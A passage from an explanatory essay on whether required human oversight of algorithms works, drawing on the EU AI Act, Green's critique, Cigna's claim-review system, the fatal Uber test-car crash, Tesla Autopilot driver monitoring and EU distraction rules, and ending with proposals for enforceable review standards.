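The same regulation weakened a duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient understanding of it, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding.

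Once the duties apply, breaking them can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). That is a serious fine, but a regulator must first show that the oversight was ineffective.

### Can a human requirement do harm?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do more harm than good. It finds that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that they can't. The policies then make a faulty algorithm look acceptable because a person is checking it, and agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

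Green wrote about governments, but his argument fits PxDx well. A former Cigna official who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that colleagues thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers approved it. The doctors' signatures made a software match look like a medical decision. Without them, Cigna would have had to defend using the list to decide what patients need.

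Instead, Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could adopt it.

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight that suggest a reply, though they did not write them as one. If oversight fails because reviewers lack information, time, authority or motivation, a law can require those things instead of dropping human review. Duolingo's new guidelines and the Swedish screening trial suggest that some designs work. Removing the human requirement would also remove people like the outside doctor who overturned van Terheyden's denial.

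Green would accept human oversight if an agency could show that it works, which is close to Article 14's requirement that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". The two positions differ over who has to provide the evidence and when. Green would require it from the agency before the system is used. Under the AI Act, a company may be able to start with a completed checklist, and the evidence may arrive only after something has gone wrong. Green's approach would probably prevent more harm, but it would also delay useful systems, and a review board with many applications could itself end up approving them without proper scrutiny.

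### A safety driver in a test car

A person who supervises a self-driving car is a human on the loop. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at her phone.

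The investigators also examined the decisions that had made so much depend on her attention. Uber had originally put two people in each test car but removed the second in the autumn of 2017. Uber also had a camera pointed at the driver, and managers could have checked the recordings to see whether drivers were watching the road, but they rarely did. Like Cigna's scorecard, the recordings could have shown the company that a required person was not doing the job.

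The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had built in a one-second delay before it responded, so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres away. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the software was driving.

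The Board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The last person in the chain took most of the blame, which is close to what Rasmussen's account would predict. Uber later put a second person back in its test cars and began monitoring drivers in real time.

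### Hands on the wheel or eyes on the road

Ordinary cars with driver assistance can steer and keep their distance, but the driver must supervise them. Carmakers have two main ways of checking that drivers do so:

| | What it measures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Steering-wheel sensor | Small turning forces on the wheel, or in some cars the touch of a hand | A driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, or hang a weight on it |
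| Camera | Where the driver's head or eyes point | Darkness or sunglasses can confuse some cameras, and a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else |

The first method mostly tests presence, while the second comes closer to testing attention.

For years, Tesla relied mainly on the steering wheel to monitor drivers, and in 2021 it began using a camera inside some cars. In December 2023, it recalled about two million cars in the US because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car-safety regulator, thought Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. The recall was a software update that added more prominent warnings and extra checks that the driver was paying attention.

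The regulator published its findings in April 2024. Of the 467 crashes it had sorted by type, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. The regulator concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak given how freely they could use Autopilot. It also opened an inquiry into the recall itself, because updated cars were still crashing and part of the fix was optional and easy for drivers to reverse.

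In August 2025, a jury held Tesla one-third responsible for one such crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The driver was using Autopilot in Florida in 2019 when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His Tesla went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that the driver alone was responsible, noting that he had his foot on the accelerator. The company said it would appeal.

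The regulator's inquiry into the recall was still open at the time of the verdict. In January 2026, Tesla stopped including Autopilot's steering feature in new cars in the US and Canada. It now promotes a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which relies more on the camera. In December 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the newest version would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although most US states prohibit texting while driving. Even a camera that measures attention well may do little to keep drivers attentive if the carmaker decides how much attention to require.

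### Ratings that test the monitor

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US car insurers, sets its own standard. In March 2024, it rated the safeguards of 14 driver-assistance systems. Its testers looked away from the road or took their hands off the wheel, then recorded whether the car detected it, how soon it warned them and what it did if they ignored the warnings. The institute rated no system good, one acceptable (from Lexus), two marginal and 11 poor, including both of Tesla's.

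The Institute has changed car design before. When it first rated headlights in 2016, only one of 31 midsize cars was available with good ones, and carmakers improved theirs considerably over the following years. But they needed good headlights to win the Institute's main safety award, which many of them advertise. The 2024 ratings of driver assistance did not count towards that award, so a poor rating mattered less to carmakers. A strict monitor, unlike a better headlight, also annoys drivers.

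Evidence on whether warnings make drivers more attentive is mixed. In another 2024 study by the Institute, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers learned to respond quickly, so fewer warnings escalated. But they also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of a warning, apparently because they had learned how long they had to respond.

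EU law sets numerical limits on driver distraction. New types of car have had to include a distraction warning since July 2024, and all new cars were due to follow in July 2026. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn drivers who look down, for example at a phone, for longer than 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. Drivers can switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. The limit isn't strict, since a car at 100 km/h travels almost 100 metres in 3.5 seconds. But a laboratory can test whether a car meets it, and manufacturers can't sell a type of car in the EU if it fails.

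### What makes a rule bite

Unlike Article 14, the EU's distraction rule combines a measurable standard, a physical test and consequences for the maker if it fails. Lawmakers could not simply copy this rule for hiring or credit scoring, because a camera cannot show whether a reviewer has understood a file. A minimum reading time would be easy to measure, but a doctor reviewing insurance claims could leave each file open for five minutes while doing something else, much as some drivers hang a weight on the steering wheel to make it seem that they are holding it.

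The measure therefore has to be close to the result the rule is meant to protect. A regulator could mix old claims that independent doctors had already judged into an insurer's queue and count how many wrong denials the medical directors signed. The test would need to run unannounced and at the normal caseload, because a director who knows which claims are tests will read those carefully. Using old claims would also keep the test from harming patients.

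The penalty has to fall on the company that sets the caseload. If regulators punished only the medical director, the insurer could replace that doctor and keep the quota. If an insurer failed to comply, regulators could instead make it reopen, at its own expense, every denial from the same process. That would make small denials much less attractive. For a nerve test that costs a few hundred dollars, the insurer might again find it cheaper to pay the claim, as Cigna did before it added the test to its list.
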